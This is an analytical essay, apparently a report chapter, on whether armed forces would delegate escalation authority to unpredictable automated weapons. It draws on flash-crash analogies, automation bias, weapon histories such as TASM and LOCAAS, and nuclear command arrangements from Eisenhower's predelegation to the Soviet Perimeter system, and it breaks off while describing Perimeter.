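# Military Reluctance to Delegate Escalation Authority to Unpredictable Machines

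## What would it mean to give a machine authority to escalate?

Armed forces have for decades let machines detect and track targets and, in a few roles, fire on them. Researchers in strategic studies and artificial intelligence (AI) governance disagree about whether armed forces would also let a machine start a war or turn a small war into a large one. Some fear a war in which automated forces on both sides react to each other faster than people can follow. Skeptics answer that such a war would require armed forces to give the authority to escalate, which they guard closely, to machines whose behavior nobody can fully predict. Neither side has much evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) reviewed the arguments as they apply to nuclear weapons and judged it too early to settle the matter empirically.

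### Escalation and the right to order it

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the research organization RAND for the US Air Force, gives a standard definition of escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a limit one or both sides consider important. The limit may be a border, a kind of target or a kind of weapon. Each side sets its own limits, can change them during the war, and often leaves the enemy to guess what they are. The study followed a 2004 war game in which the fighting got out of control, surprising both players and controllers.

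A government can escalate deliberately, to gain an advantage, stave off defeat or send a warning, but it can also escalate without meaning to. Inadvertent escalation happens when a government does something it considers routine and the enemy sees it as a grave step. Accidental escalation happens when, for example, a crew bombs the wrong building or strays over a frontier. The RAND researchers thought it almost axiomatic that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons", though they added that forces with faster and longer-ranged weapons cross escalation thresholds sooner.

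Escalation authority is the right to order an act that starts, widens or intensifies a conflict. Heads of government hold most of it, but a sentry who may shoot in self-defense holds some too, because that shot could start a war. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that commanders usually handle this risk by telling soldiers they may defend themselves but must not start a war, and trusting them to work out what that means on the spot. Militaries therefore already give lieutenants a small, qualified amount of the authority they supposedly will not give a machine. Any difference must lie in how far a commander can trust each of them to read the situation.

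### Four kinds of delegation

A machine's part in a decision to use force can take at least four forms, and they do not all touch escalation authority.

A machine may recommend an act while leaders still make the choice, so on paper they have delegated no authority. *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) deals with existing AI systems of this kind, which influence whether and when a state goes to war.

A machine may carry out an order that a person has already decided to give. Horowitz's example is the US Emergency Action Message system, which automatically passed a nuclear launch order to commanders in the field, but only after a person activated it.

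A machine may act under conditions that people set in advance. Since at least the 1980s, some air and missile defenses have had an automatic mode for attacks that come too fast for a crew to handle. Once a warship's crew switches this mode on, the system finds incoming missiles and shoots them down without further approval. The crew has decided, in general terms, that the system should fire at any target that meets the conditions.

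Or a machine may decide for itself, which means only that no person has settled whether this kind of situation calls for force. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) illustrates the distinction with two weapons that hunt enemy radars. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, can circle for more than two and a half hours looking for a radar to dive into, but it cannot return, so whoever launches one has already chosen to use lethal force. A reusable drone with the same sensor could fly patrols before any fighting had begun. If it may fire without human approval, its commander has delegated the choice of target and potentially, in Scharre's view, the decision to start hostilities.

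The last two forms differ only in degree. An order can leave the machine little to decide, as in "Fire at missiles closing on this ship," or a great deal, as in "Defend this area against hostile aircraft," where it must first decide what counts as hostile.

A weapon's capabilities are also a limited guide to the authority it has. US policy classes weapons by whether an operator selects the target, can step in to stop an engagement, or does neither, and the same hardware can move between classes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can run a whole mission on its own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target.

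### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the right to decide, while effective control belongs to whoever or whatever settles the outcome in practice. The two usually go together, but a hypothetical case shows how someone can have one without the other.

A frigate in a disputed strait might have a defense system that fires on each drone it classifies as threatening after four seconds, unless the duty officer presses a veto key. One night a dozen drones approach together and the system marks them all. The officer would need to know whose they are, whether they are armed, and whether shooting them down would bring a neighboring state into a war. The system has been right in every drill. Four seconds pass without the officer pressing the key, and the ship fires. The officer formally allowed this, but the decision rested on the software's classification alone.

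*Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes that Congress require a minimum time for human review, because an operator without a few seconds to think will approve the machine's recommendation without judging it. The proposal would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which presumably include the frigate's.

Requiring the officer to approve each shot (a "human in the loop"), instead of relying on a veto, would help little unless the officer had time and information. An essay in the US Army War College's online journal, War Room (2026), predicts that overloaded staff will bundle decisions together and defer too readily to AI recommendations, maintaining at best "an illusion of human control". This is a forecast, but it is based on a weakness that psychologists have measured.

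The weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people performed a monitoring task with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse, missing events it failed to flag and following its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct. The aid had no power to act, so a machine that only makes recommendations can still effectively control the decision. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* lists inadvertent escalation among the possible results in national security work.

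Real accidents are harder to interpret than experiments. Horowitz attributes the 2009 Air France crash to pilots who trusted the autopilot over their own training, while Scharre cites the same flight as a case of pilots who trusted the automation too little and intervened unnecessarily.

In Scharre's account, an operator stays in control only if they can predict what the system will do in the place where it operates, including when it will fail, and can correct it when it goes wrong. The frigate's officer had almost no chance to correct the system, so control depended on predicting what it would do.

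### What makes a machine unpredictable

A machine is unpredictable, as the term is used here, when its users cannot tell beforehand what it will do in the conditions it will meet. It need not behave erratically. Automated systems do exactly what they are programmed to do, as Scharre points out, and this causes problems when the programming does not suit the situation.

Ordinary software faults are one cause. A complex program has more possible interactions among its parts than any team can test, so some faults stay hidden until the system is in use.

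Machines can also behave unpredictably in conditions their designers did not plan for. In 1983, Soviet warning satellites registered sunlight reflected off clouds as five American missile launches. Unplanned conditions are a particular problem for systems that learn from examples. Horowitz notes that developers would have to use simulated data to train an AI model to recognize a nuclear attack, because there is no large record of real ones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and unanticipated escalation among the new risks of AI weapons.

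An enemy can also cause the failure on purpose by breaking into the software, feeding false data to the sensors, or learning how the system reacts and then provoking the reaction it wants. Scharre calls this last method behavioral hacking. Designers face a tradeoff because more regular behavior makes a system easier for both its own side and the enemy to predict.

Neither side can rehearse how its machines will interact with the opponent's, because each keeps its software secret. On the first day of war, a system that passed every test may face an adversary's system that responds in a way no tester anticipated. Airliners and power stations are also complex, but everyone around them is trying to make them work, while an adversary is trying to make a military system fail.

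Skeptics of automation sometimes forget that people are unpredictable too. Scharre responds that people err in different ways from one another, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, whereas thousands of copies of one program can.

### From flash crash to flash war

The central example behind fears of machine-speed war comes from finance. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes; the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania puts the market's losses at about $1 trillion. According to US regulators, this "flash crash" began when one automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, triggering other firms' high-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell in milliseconds. Other researchers disputed that account, and in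 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre, reviewing the dispute in 2016, concluded only that automated trading had at least made the crash worse. Regulators responded to the crash with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price drops too quickly. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015.

Scharre extends the argument from markets to war. Suppose one side's drones classify a maneuver as an attack and fire, the other side's drones automatically fire back, and the fighting spreads before a commander on either side has understood the first exchange. This would be a flash war, a conflict that starts or grows through interacting automated systems faster than people can intervene. Writing in Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre called the prospect "downright disastrous" because no outside authority can halt a war the way circuit breakers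 halt trading. The crash is good evidence that competing algorithms can together produce a result their owners did not foresee, but poor evidence of how likely a flash war is. Trading firms had already given their algorithms authority to trade, while armed forces would first have to give theirs equivalent authority.

### The skeptics' argument

Skeptics doubt that armed forces would ever do so. Their reasons come down to four premises:

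1. Commanders want control over their forces, above all over the most destructive weapons.
2. Nuclear rules forbid any use that the proper authority has not ordered.
3. Civilian leaders reserve for themselves the decision to start or widen a war.
4. Armed forces do not field weapons that they cannot rely on.

It should follow from these premises that armed forces will not give escalation authority to machines they cannot predict, and that a flash war is unlikely because it requires machines to have that authority.

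Horowitz argues that AI may not upset the nuclear balance because leaders dislike tying their own hands in a crisis, states have built elaborate systems to make sure that any nuclear use is deliberate, and militaries, above all, "want their systems to work". Horowitz qualifies this conclusion: states that are confident they could absorb a nuclear strike and hit back should be cautious with AI, but states that lack that confidence may gamble. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, argues more firmly that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch now or later, but it also includes machine speed among the ways AI could push people toward choosing war.

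The premises are not equally strong. The first and last describe what militaries want, and militaries may want something else more. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States would do if its competitors went "to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre rejects the idea that an AI arms race is under way but warns that belief in one could lead rivals to cut corners on testing. The nuclear rules don't cover the opening shots of a conventional war. Civilian leaders control the decision to go to war through the orders they give, but inadvertent escalation happens without an order.

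A larger gap is that all four premises concern authority that somebody knowingly hands over, whereas the frigate's officer lost effective control without anyone deciding to take it away. We therefore cannot test the argument on official policy alone. For each case, we have to ask what the armed force delegated, whether that act could escalate a conflict, and who decided in practice. On the frigate, the navy had delegated the choice of which drones to shoot at, which looks tactical but could start a war in a disputed strait. The software made that decision in practice, although the officer held a veto and the navy's admirals could truthfully say they had never authorized a machine to start a war.

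## Why would commanders refuse to hand such decisions over?

The first of the skeptics' four premises is that commanders want control out of self-interest, because they suffer when a weapon does something they did not intend. Horowitz took up the problem in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of a talk on the same work, he concentrated on two features of autonomous weapons, which may act faster than weapons that wait for a person and may leave people with less control over choices on the battlefield. Officers have reason to want the speed and to fear the loss of control, so their willingness to delegate depends largely on which matters more to them.

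### What a commander stands to lose

Commanders answer for what their weapons do. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy in the same place, so he authorized fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were hurt. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He now thinks that software that flags contradictions in the reports might have helped him, but he opposes letting a machine make such a decision in close ground combat.

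Officers have good reason to be wary of software if they would be blamed for its choices as they are for their own. Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, made this point to Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), saying that somebody would still have to activate a drone swarm and would be accountable if it went wrong. Critics of autonomous weapons are less sure that anyone would be held accountable, because a machine can't be court-martialed and the law may not say clearly who is responsible instead. If they are right, fear of blame restrains commanders less than Horowitz expects.

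A commander also needs a weapon's actions to fit a plan. An ambush fails if one gun opens fire early, and a ship that a government has sent to deter a neighbor does harm if it shoots first. The more destructive the weapon, the more this matters. Horowitz quotes Robin Rand, who headed Air Force Global Strike Command in 2016 and wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber: "I like the man in the loop". Rand stressed the bomber's nuclear mission in particular.

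Commanders also fear that autonomous weapons would hit their own side. Even though *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) supports a ban on these weapons and expects competition to spread them, it concedes that the danger of friendly fire at machine speed gives armed forces a reason to keep people involved in decisions. But the same fear would lead commanders to want more automation if software identified targets better than tired soldiers do. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and people made most of those mistakes.

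Against these risks a commander has to set what delegation offers, which is mainly a faster response. A little arithmetic shows when that is worth having. Let *p* be the chance of a real surprise attack on a ship on a given night and *s* the loss that an instant automatic response would prevent. Let *q* be the chance that the machine fires when nobody is attacking, and *C* the cost of the incident or war that follows. Delegation pays only if

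*p* × *s* > *q* × *C*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the response would save one ship and that an accidental war would do as much harm as losing a hundred. If the chance of attack on a given night is one in 10,000, the machine must fire wrongly less than once in a million nights. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to one in 100, one wrong shot in 10,000 nights becomes tolerable, although the machine has not improved. Its error rate may even have risen, because a crisis brings more aircraft, more jamming and stranger maneuvers than the designers planned for.

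So the incentive argument is strong for a quiet patrol and weaker in a crisis, which is when a flash war could actually start.

It also fits field commanders better than senior leaders, who hold most of the authority to escalate. Horowitz told Schneider that a rogue drone swarm worries him less than senior leaders who trust AI tools too much, because the training, procedures and incentives that restrain people in the field "don't necessarily apply to senior leaders". An incident during the 2026 war with Iran suggests how such trust could go wrong. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts CNN's report that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons program. Aircraft were already in the air when someone found the error, and one of CNN's sources believed the episode "almost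 started a war". How the analyst used the AI is not publicly known, but no commander had delegated anything to a weapon, so distrust of autonomous weapons offered no protection.

Accountability does not have to lead to refusal either. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control an autonomous weapon because they design it, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. Deveraux quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, who thinks talk of humans in or out of the loop "muddles more than it clarifies". Deveraux recommends certified staffs, limits set for each mission and formal investigation of unintended engagements, and warns against reserving launch authority for unnecessarily senior officers. On this view, a commander can accept blame for the weapon and still use it, much as with artillery.

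### A missile that searched for ships

If commanders dislike weapons that choose their own targets, the history of those weapons should reflect it. The best-known test case is the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, or TASM, which the US Navy put aboard surface ships in 1982 and submarines in 1983. The U.S. Naval Institute gives it a range of several hundred miles and a 1,000-pound warhead. The destroyer *Merrill* received the first Tomahawk installation for sea trials, followed by the battleship *New Jersey*.

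Because of its long range, the missile had to find its target on its own. A ship's crew cannot see a target hundreds of miles away, and the target keeps moving while the missile flies. At roughly 500 miles an hour, a missile needs half an hour to cover 250 miles. In that time, a warship doing 30 knots could travel 17 miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 900 square miles.

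The crew therefore fired the TASM along a bearing with an estimated distance. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a technical history of the missile family, the missile began to weave from side to side some way short of the expected position, listening for enemy radar emissions and using its own radar to lock on to a ship. Work adds that the search pattern covered the area the target could have reached at full speed since launch.

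The captain thus decided to attack, and the missile selected which ship to hit. This could escalate a conflict, because a missile that hit a neutral freighter or a warship from a country outside the fighting might bring in a new enemy, and nobody aboard the launching ship would see the strike. Ramos lists the open ocean among the uncluttered places where autonomous weapons may work, but busy shipping lanes are cluttered.

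The Navy never used the TASM in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s. Officers had grounds to distrust it, since a captain who fired one would answer for a choice made far over the horizon and might waste an expensive missile on empty sea. Work does not say why the missile was retired, but the timing fits the loss of its main targets better than it fits distrust. The TASM searched for ships in much the same way throughout its service, whereas after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the US Navy no longer faced a large hostile surface fleet. The land-attack Tomahawk, meanwhile, had targets in one crisis after another and presumably took priority for money and launcher space.

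Rivalry between services explains little, since the Navy was buying the missile for its own ships and submarines. Later plans also suggest that the Navy's needs changed. *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2*, published by the naval affairs organization CIMSEC, reported that the Navy was again pursuing an anti-ship Tomahawk and expected it in the fleet in 2022. That would be strong evidence against the distrust explanation only if the new missile searched for targets as independently as the old one.

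Distrust may have made the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) easier to give up, but it can't explain why the Navy fielded the missile and kept it until the Cold War ended. The case complicates the argument that commanders would refuse to delegate such decisions, because a cautious navy spent about a decade carrying a weapon that could choose which ship to attack.

### The weapon that leaders stopped

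After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed a small flying munition called the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, to hunt mobile missile launchers that fired and then drove off to hide. According to Work, it could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched the signatures in its library of approved targets. Although it passed its tests, the Pentagon's leaders declined to field it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or flew for longer.

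A data link could have let an operator approve each attack. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that the program had become the Air Force's top priority in armament development, but that its future might depend on adding a "man-in-the-loop". Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, later showed that this was possible in a test that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. With an operator in the loop, the weapon flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes, searched with a laser radar and reported the targets it found.

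According to Work, the link would have added cost and given an enemy something new to attack, so the weapon never entered service. Distrust and cost are hard to separate here, because leaders would not accept the weapon without an operator, and the link that might have changed their minds made it more expensive. Work was also arguing that the Pentagon can be trusted with autonomous weapons, and a story about leaders who turned one down helps that argument.

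Institutional self-interest is a rival explanation for any such Air Force decision. *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, blames the service's slowness to adopt remotely piloted drones on a pilot-centered leadership culture. That explanation seems a poor fit for LOCAAS, a munition that would not have replaced any pilots and that the Air Force itself had ranked first. The culture also did not last, since the service sharply increased funding for autonomous fighter aircraft in 2024.

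Work's history also includes an autonomous weapon that leaders accepted, the CAPTOR mine, which the Navy fielded in 1979. Anchored in deep water, it listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at one without human approval. It did not attack surface ships, no civilians traveled at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. Comparing it with LOCAAS suggests that commanders object less to autonomy than to the chance of hitting the wrong thing, and that much of their objection disappears when the weapon's location and targets are tightly limited.

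People can also keep distrusting a technology after the reasons for distrust are gone. Horowitz calls the period in which a technology is better than its users believe a "trust gap". During the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loaders and repeaters that already worked well, and their army probably fought worse as a result. Horowitz also cites a survey in which soldiers preferred air support from crewed aircraft to identical support from drones. This only partly supports skeptics of flash war, because such caution can limit the use of even good machines but fades as people gain experience with them.

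### The pressure to be faster

One argument against relying on commanders' reluctance is that human control takes time. When a person controls a drone remotely, the signal must travel to the operator and back, and the operator must think. Altmann and Sauer argue that an armed force can gain a clear tactical advantage by removing this delay. Some situations may allow a few seconds for communication and a few minutes for thought, but against a fast swarm attacking from several directions, the delay could lose the battle. Officers with good reason to keep control would then give it up to avoid defeat.

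Altmann and Sauer quote Work as saying in March 2016, while he was deputy secretary of defense, that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine except in things "that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added, as in his question about "Terminators", that a competitor might delegate more, so the refusal depended on what the competitor did. An Army War College article co-written by Michael Saxon repeats his blunter 2015 prediction that, against a fully autonomous enemy, a force that keeps people in its decisions may find its machines "hopelessly outmaneuvered and quickly destroyed".

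Altmann and Sauer argue that this advantage could set off a flash war in a crisis. If rival swarms patrol close together, each side has reason to program its own to fire at the first sign of an attack, since a swarm that waits may not survive. They compare this to two Amazon sellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other in 2011 until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. One seller eventually noticed, and nobody had bought the book, but in a war there might be no time to notice the problem.

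The danger of waiting gives armed forces a motive to delegate, but they may not act on it. Jamming is another source of pressure. Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan because jamming would make communication impossible. A commander who has lost the link to a weapon can't keep control by waiting, and the weapon is useless unless it can operate autonomously. Institutions may add to the pressure too. In the autumn of 2026, Keating reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI, and its officers will presumably build their careers on using such systems.

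Older scholarship gives another reason to doubt that soldiers are naturally cautious. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) argued that military organizations tend to prefer the offensive because attacking lets them follow their own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's, and because offensive doctrines help justify larger budgets and more independence from civilians. Jack Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) found a similar bias in the French, German and Russian war plans of 1914, which committed all three armies to attacks that went badly. This preference is only a tendency, since France, one of Posen's cases, adopted a defensive doctrine between the world wars.

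This scholarship implies that officers could have reasons both to reject and to want such machines. If officers like to attack because it reduces uncertainty, they should dislike a weapon that adds to it. But a plan that depends on striking first requires speed, which makes a fast machine more tempting. Officers who want control also do not necessarily favor restraint. The general staffs of 1914 wanted control over their own operations, and their plans still left governments very little time to stop a war.

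### When does restraint hold?

A simple game makes the disagreement more precise. Two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to keep people involved in decisions to fire or to delegate those decisions to machines. The table lists invented payoffs, with A's first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps people in the decision | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in the decision | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
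| A delegates | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, at 4. Delegating alone is worth 3, because it brings an advantage in speed but also the risk of an accidental war. Mutual delegation is worth 2, and holding back while the other side delegates is worth 1. Each state therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do, so mutual restraint and mutual delegation are both stable. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side needs assurance that the other will hold back.

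With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If being slower becomes more frightening, so that the payoff for the slower side drops from 1 to −7, A needs to be more than 90 percent sure that B will hold back. Neither state has become more aggressive, and both still prefer mutual restraint. The warning about perceptions in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* therefore matters, because just believing that B is racing can be enough to make A race.

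It is hard for a state to verify that a rival's weapons are under human control. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one can look identical from outside, and the difference may be a single software setting. No state would let a rival inspect that software, and its owner could change the setting back minutes after an inspection.

With other payoffs, assurance is useless or unnecessary. Suppose that delegating alone is worth 5, perhaps because it promises a quick victory. Each state then does better by delegating, whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 although they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round mutual trust does not help, because a state that trusts its rival to hold back can still get 5 instead of 4 by delegating. If, in the original table, mutual delegation is instead worth 0 because it is so likely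 to cause a disastrous war, restraint is stable without trust, since even a state that expects its rival to delegate prefers to stay slow and get 1 instead of 0.

The skeptics' argument holds only under this last set of payoffs, or under the first set if both sides have a good deal of confidence. It is stronger when machines are unpredictable, because delegation is then less attractive, and weaker when machines are better or merely test well. The game also treats a state as a single player, although a captain may fear an accidental shot far more than a ministry does if the ministry is worried about losing the next war.

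How much a state loses by being slow depends on what it can survive. If the slower side can still strike back, it loses little by waiting. The table shows this logic, which underlies Horowitz's distinction between secure and insecure nuclear powers.

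## Does the always/never rule keep machines out of nuclear decisions?

Nuclear weapons seem to be the skeptics' best case. Their second premise, that nuclear rules forbid any use the proper authority has not ordered, is true but incomplete. The same rules also require that a proper order always get through, even after an attack has killed the people who would normally give it. *Guarding the Guardians* (Feaver, 1992), a study of civilian control over the American nuclear arsenal, calls this the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when ordered and never go off or get used otherwise.

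Most measures that serve one of the two demands weaken the other. If only the president can release the weapons, an enemy can disarm the country by killing the president or cutting the telephone lines. If twenty generals can release them too, the country can still strike back, but any of them could start a nuclear war through error or madness.

Feaver distinguished two ways of settling the conflict. Under assertive control, civilian leaders hold something the weapons need, such as a code, so that officers cannot fire on their own. Under delegative control, officers have everything they need to fire, and leaders trust them to wait for an order. An article in War on the Rocks describes states moving "back and forth between delegative and assertive postures", and Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* adds that some may change posture during a crisis to avoid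 having a force that fails when they most need it. A state's peacetime rules are therefore weak evidence of what it would do on the brink of war.

### Codes, keys and pairs of officers

The crews of American land-based missiles work under a fairly assertive system. A launch order reaches an underground launch center as a short coded message. The two officers on duty each decode it and compare part of it with authentication codes kept in a locked safe. A match shows that the order came from someone who holds the codes, but it can't show whether the president was sober or whether the attack that prompted the order was real.

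The officers next unlock the missiles with a code included in the order. This step is called enabling, and a code controller quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compared it to cocking a pistol. Both officers then turn their launch switches together, which counts as their center's "launch vote". This is an example of the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. Many bombs and warheads also have their own coded locks, called permissive action links, which President Kennedy ordered for American weapons in Europe in 1962.

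The code in the launch order is newer than the missiles. Bruce Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of nuclear procedures, maintained that before 1977 the unlock code was 00000000, that every crew knew it, and that their checklist included making sure the panel was set to it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman.

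Blair's documents are hard to reconcile with the denial. The 1973 technical manual gives eight zeros as the panel's normal setting, and the launch checklist of the time has no step for entering anything else. A step for inserting an unlock code first appears in the 1978 edition. According to the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, in 1977 the command needed to remove the enable code from the launch centers to end their "independent launch capability". The history doesn't give the digits, so the evidence for the zeros comes from the manuals and Blair's memory. The code's location matters more than its digits, because for about fifteen years the crews had everything they needed to launch, and only discipline and the two-person rule stopped them.

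According to Blair, the command made the change because it wanted to save money by using fewer crews. That meant longer hours, so it decided to let one officer nap on duty, which crews had already been doing for years in breach of the two-person rule. The new lock made up for the sleeping officer. So a machine took over part of a person's job in a nuclear launch center, and hardly anyone would object, because the lock could only prevent a launch.

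Control over missile submarines stayed more delegative. Until the late 1990s, American crews did not need an unlock code from outside the submarine to launch, because the Navy worried that a submerged boat might never receive one.

### What a second check buys

A calculation shows how the two demands conflict. Suppose two checks fail independently, and each blocks a valid order 2 percent of the time and passes a false one 1 percent of the time. If both checks must agree, a valid order passes 96.04 percent of the time (0.98 × 0.98) and a false one 0.01 percent (0.01 × 0.01). If either check is enough, a valid order passes 99.96 percent of the time (1 − 0.02 × 0.02) and a false one 1.99 percent (1 − 0.99 × 0.99).

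| Rule | Valid orders that pass | False orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks must agree | 96.04% | 0.01% |
| Either check suffices | 99.96% | 1.99% |
| Any two of five checks | 99.9999% | 0.098% |

Accepting an order when either check passes it, instead of requiring both to agree, lets through about four more valid orders in a hundred, but 199 times as many false ones. Over a long peace, the harm far outweighs the benefit, because a valid order may never come, while garbled messages, faulty equipment and misread drills keep producing false ones. If a hundred false orders arrive over the years, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1 percent if both checks must agree and about 87 percent if either is enough.

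The last row resembles what the Air Force does. Five launch centers share control of a squadron's 50 missiles, and normally two of them must vote for a launch. The squadron can lose three centers and still fire, but a rogue crew can't fire alone. Adding checks can help meet both demands at once, up to a point.

A machine that can only block a launch, such as a coded lock, adds a check that must be passed before launch. This makes false launches rarer but the weapons somewhat less reliable. An automatic trigger, which can launch without a person, adds a second way to launch and so makes every kind of launch more likely. The "never" demand therefore gives leaders a strong reason to welcome the lock and refuse the trigger. But the "always" demand gives them a reason to want the trigger, especially if they fear an attack would leave nobody alive to give an order.

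All these figures are too optimistic because they assume that the checks fail independently. Suppose that in one case in ten, whatever fools the first check is certain to fool the second as well, perhaps because both officers are reading the same forged message. The chance that both pass a false order then rises from 0.01 percent to about 0.11 percent. Two copies of the same software would presumably share far more than a tenth of their mistakes.

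Faults in the equipment can also bypass the checks. Blair quotes a 1962 Minuteman manual on an alarm that meant about half the conditions for launch had been met and "a single error or additional malfunction" could start a countdown. Recalibrating the missile would hold off the countdown for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, a security team could park a truck on the silo lid and hope that the truck fell in and crushed the missile. Such faults are a good reason to distrust automatic launch equipment, though the Air Force kept the missile despite them.

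### Eisenhower's orders

Locks and second officers don't help if the president is dead and nobody else may order the use of nuclear weapons. President Dwight Eisenhower dealt with this by predelegation, giving commanders authority in advance to use them under stated conditions. The declassified papers are in Burr (2001), *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

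In the mid-1950s, Eisenhower authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons for air defense over American territory. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorization, which officials spent more than two years turning into detailed instructions. These covered a nuclear attack on the United States and a "major assault" on large American forces abroad, and they mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the American commander in Europe could have escalated the war by using them first.

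Commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons without the president had substantial limits. An earlier release by the National Security Archive shows that after a Soviet strategic attack, a commander had to "make every effort" to reach the president, as far as he could while preserving his command. If the Soviet Union struck the United States and the president could not be reached, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack Soviet territory. If it struck only American forces overseas, commanders could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces but could not automatically hit Soviet territory. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor.

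Eisenhower worried about the wording for years. He thought giving such authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and tried to make sure nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Kennedy tacitly kept the rules, and Lyndon Johnson approved essentially the same ones in March 1964. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in that year's election, raised the subject, Johnson denied that any such authority existed.

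This weakens the skeptics' second premise. Three presidents who badly wanted to avoid starting a nuclear war by accident still gave commanders the authority to start one, because they feared that an order would not get through in time. That authority could have escalated a conflict, but no commander ever used it, so nobody knows how much judgment a general would have exercised.

That doesn't mean they would have given a machine the same authority. Eisenhower had the deputy secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, meet the commanders in person to make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. A phrase like "major assault" requires judgment, and he relied on men whose judgment he knew. But he was much more relaxed where the situation was simple and the target was far from cities. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, summarized the cases in which commanders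 could act without consulting the president, such as against incoming bombers in the upper atmosphere or submarines about to launch missiles. The archive calls this "almost automatic". This is the same pattern as with the CAPTOR mine.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union also feared a sudden strike that would kill its leaders before they could order a reply. It relied more on machinery to ensure a response, through a system named Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, gave an early public account of the system, drawing on Russians who had designed and operated it and on American officials who confirmed key details.

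American intelligence had watched a test on November 13, 1984 without understanding what it was. In Blair's reconstruction, the General Staff, the military's top planning body, first switched the system on by sending a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles, so the General Staff was giving up its control over them in advance. From then on, the station could act if both its equipment registered a break in communications with the General Staff and its sensors detected nuclear explosions nearby.

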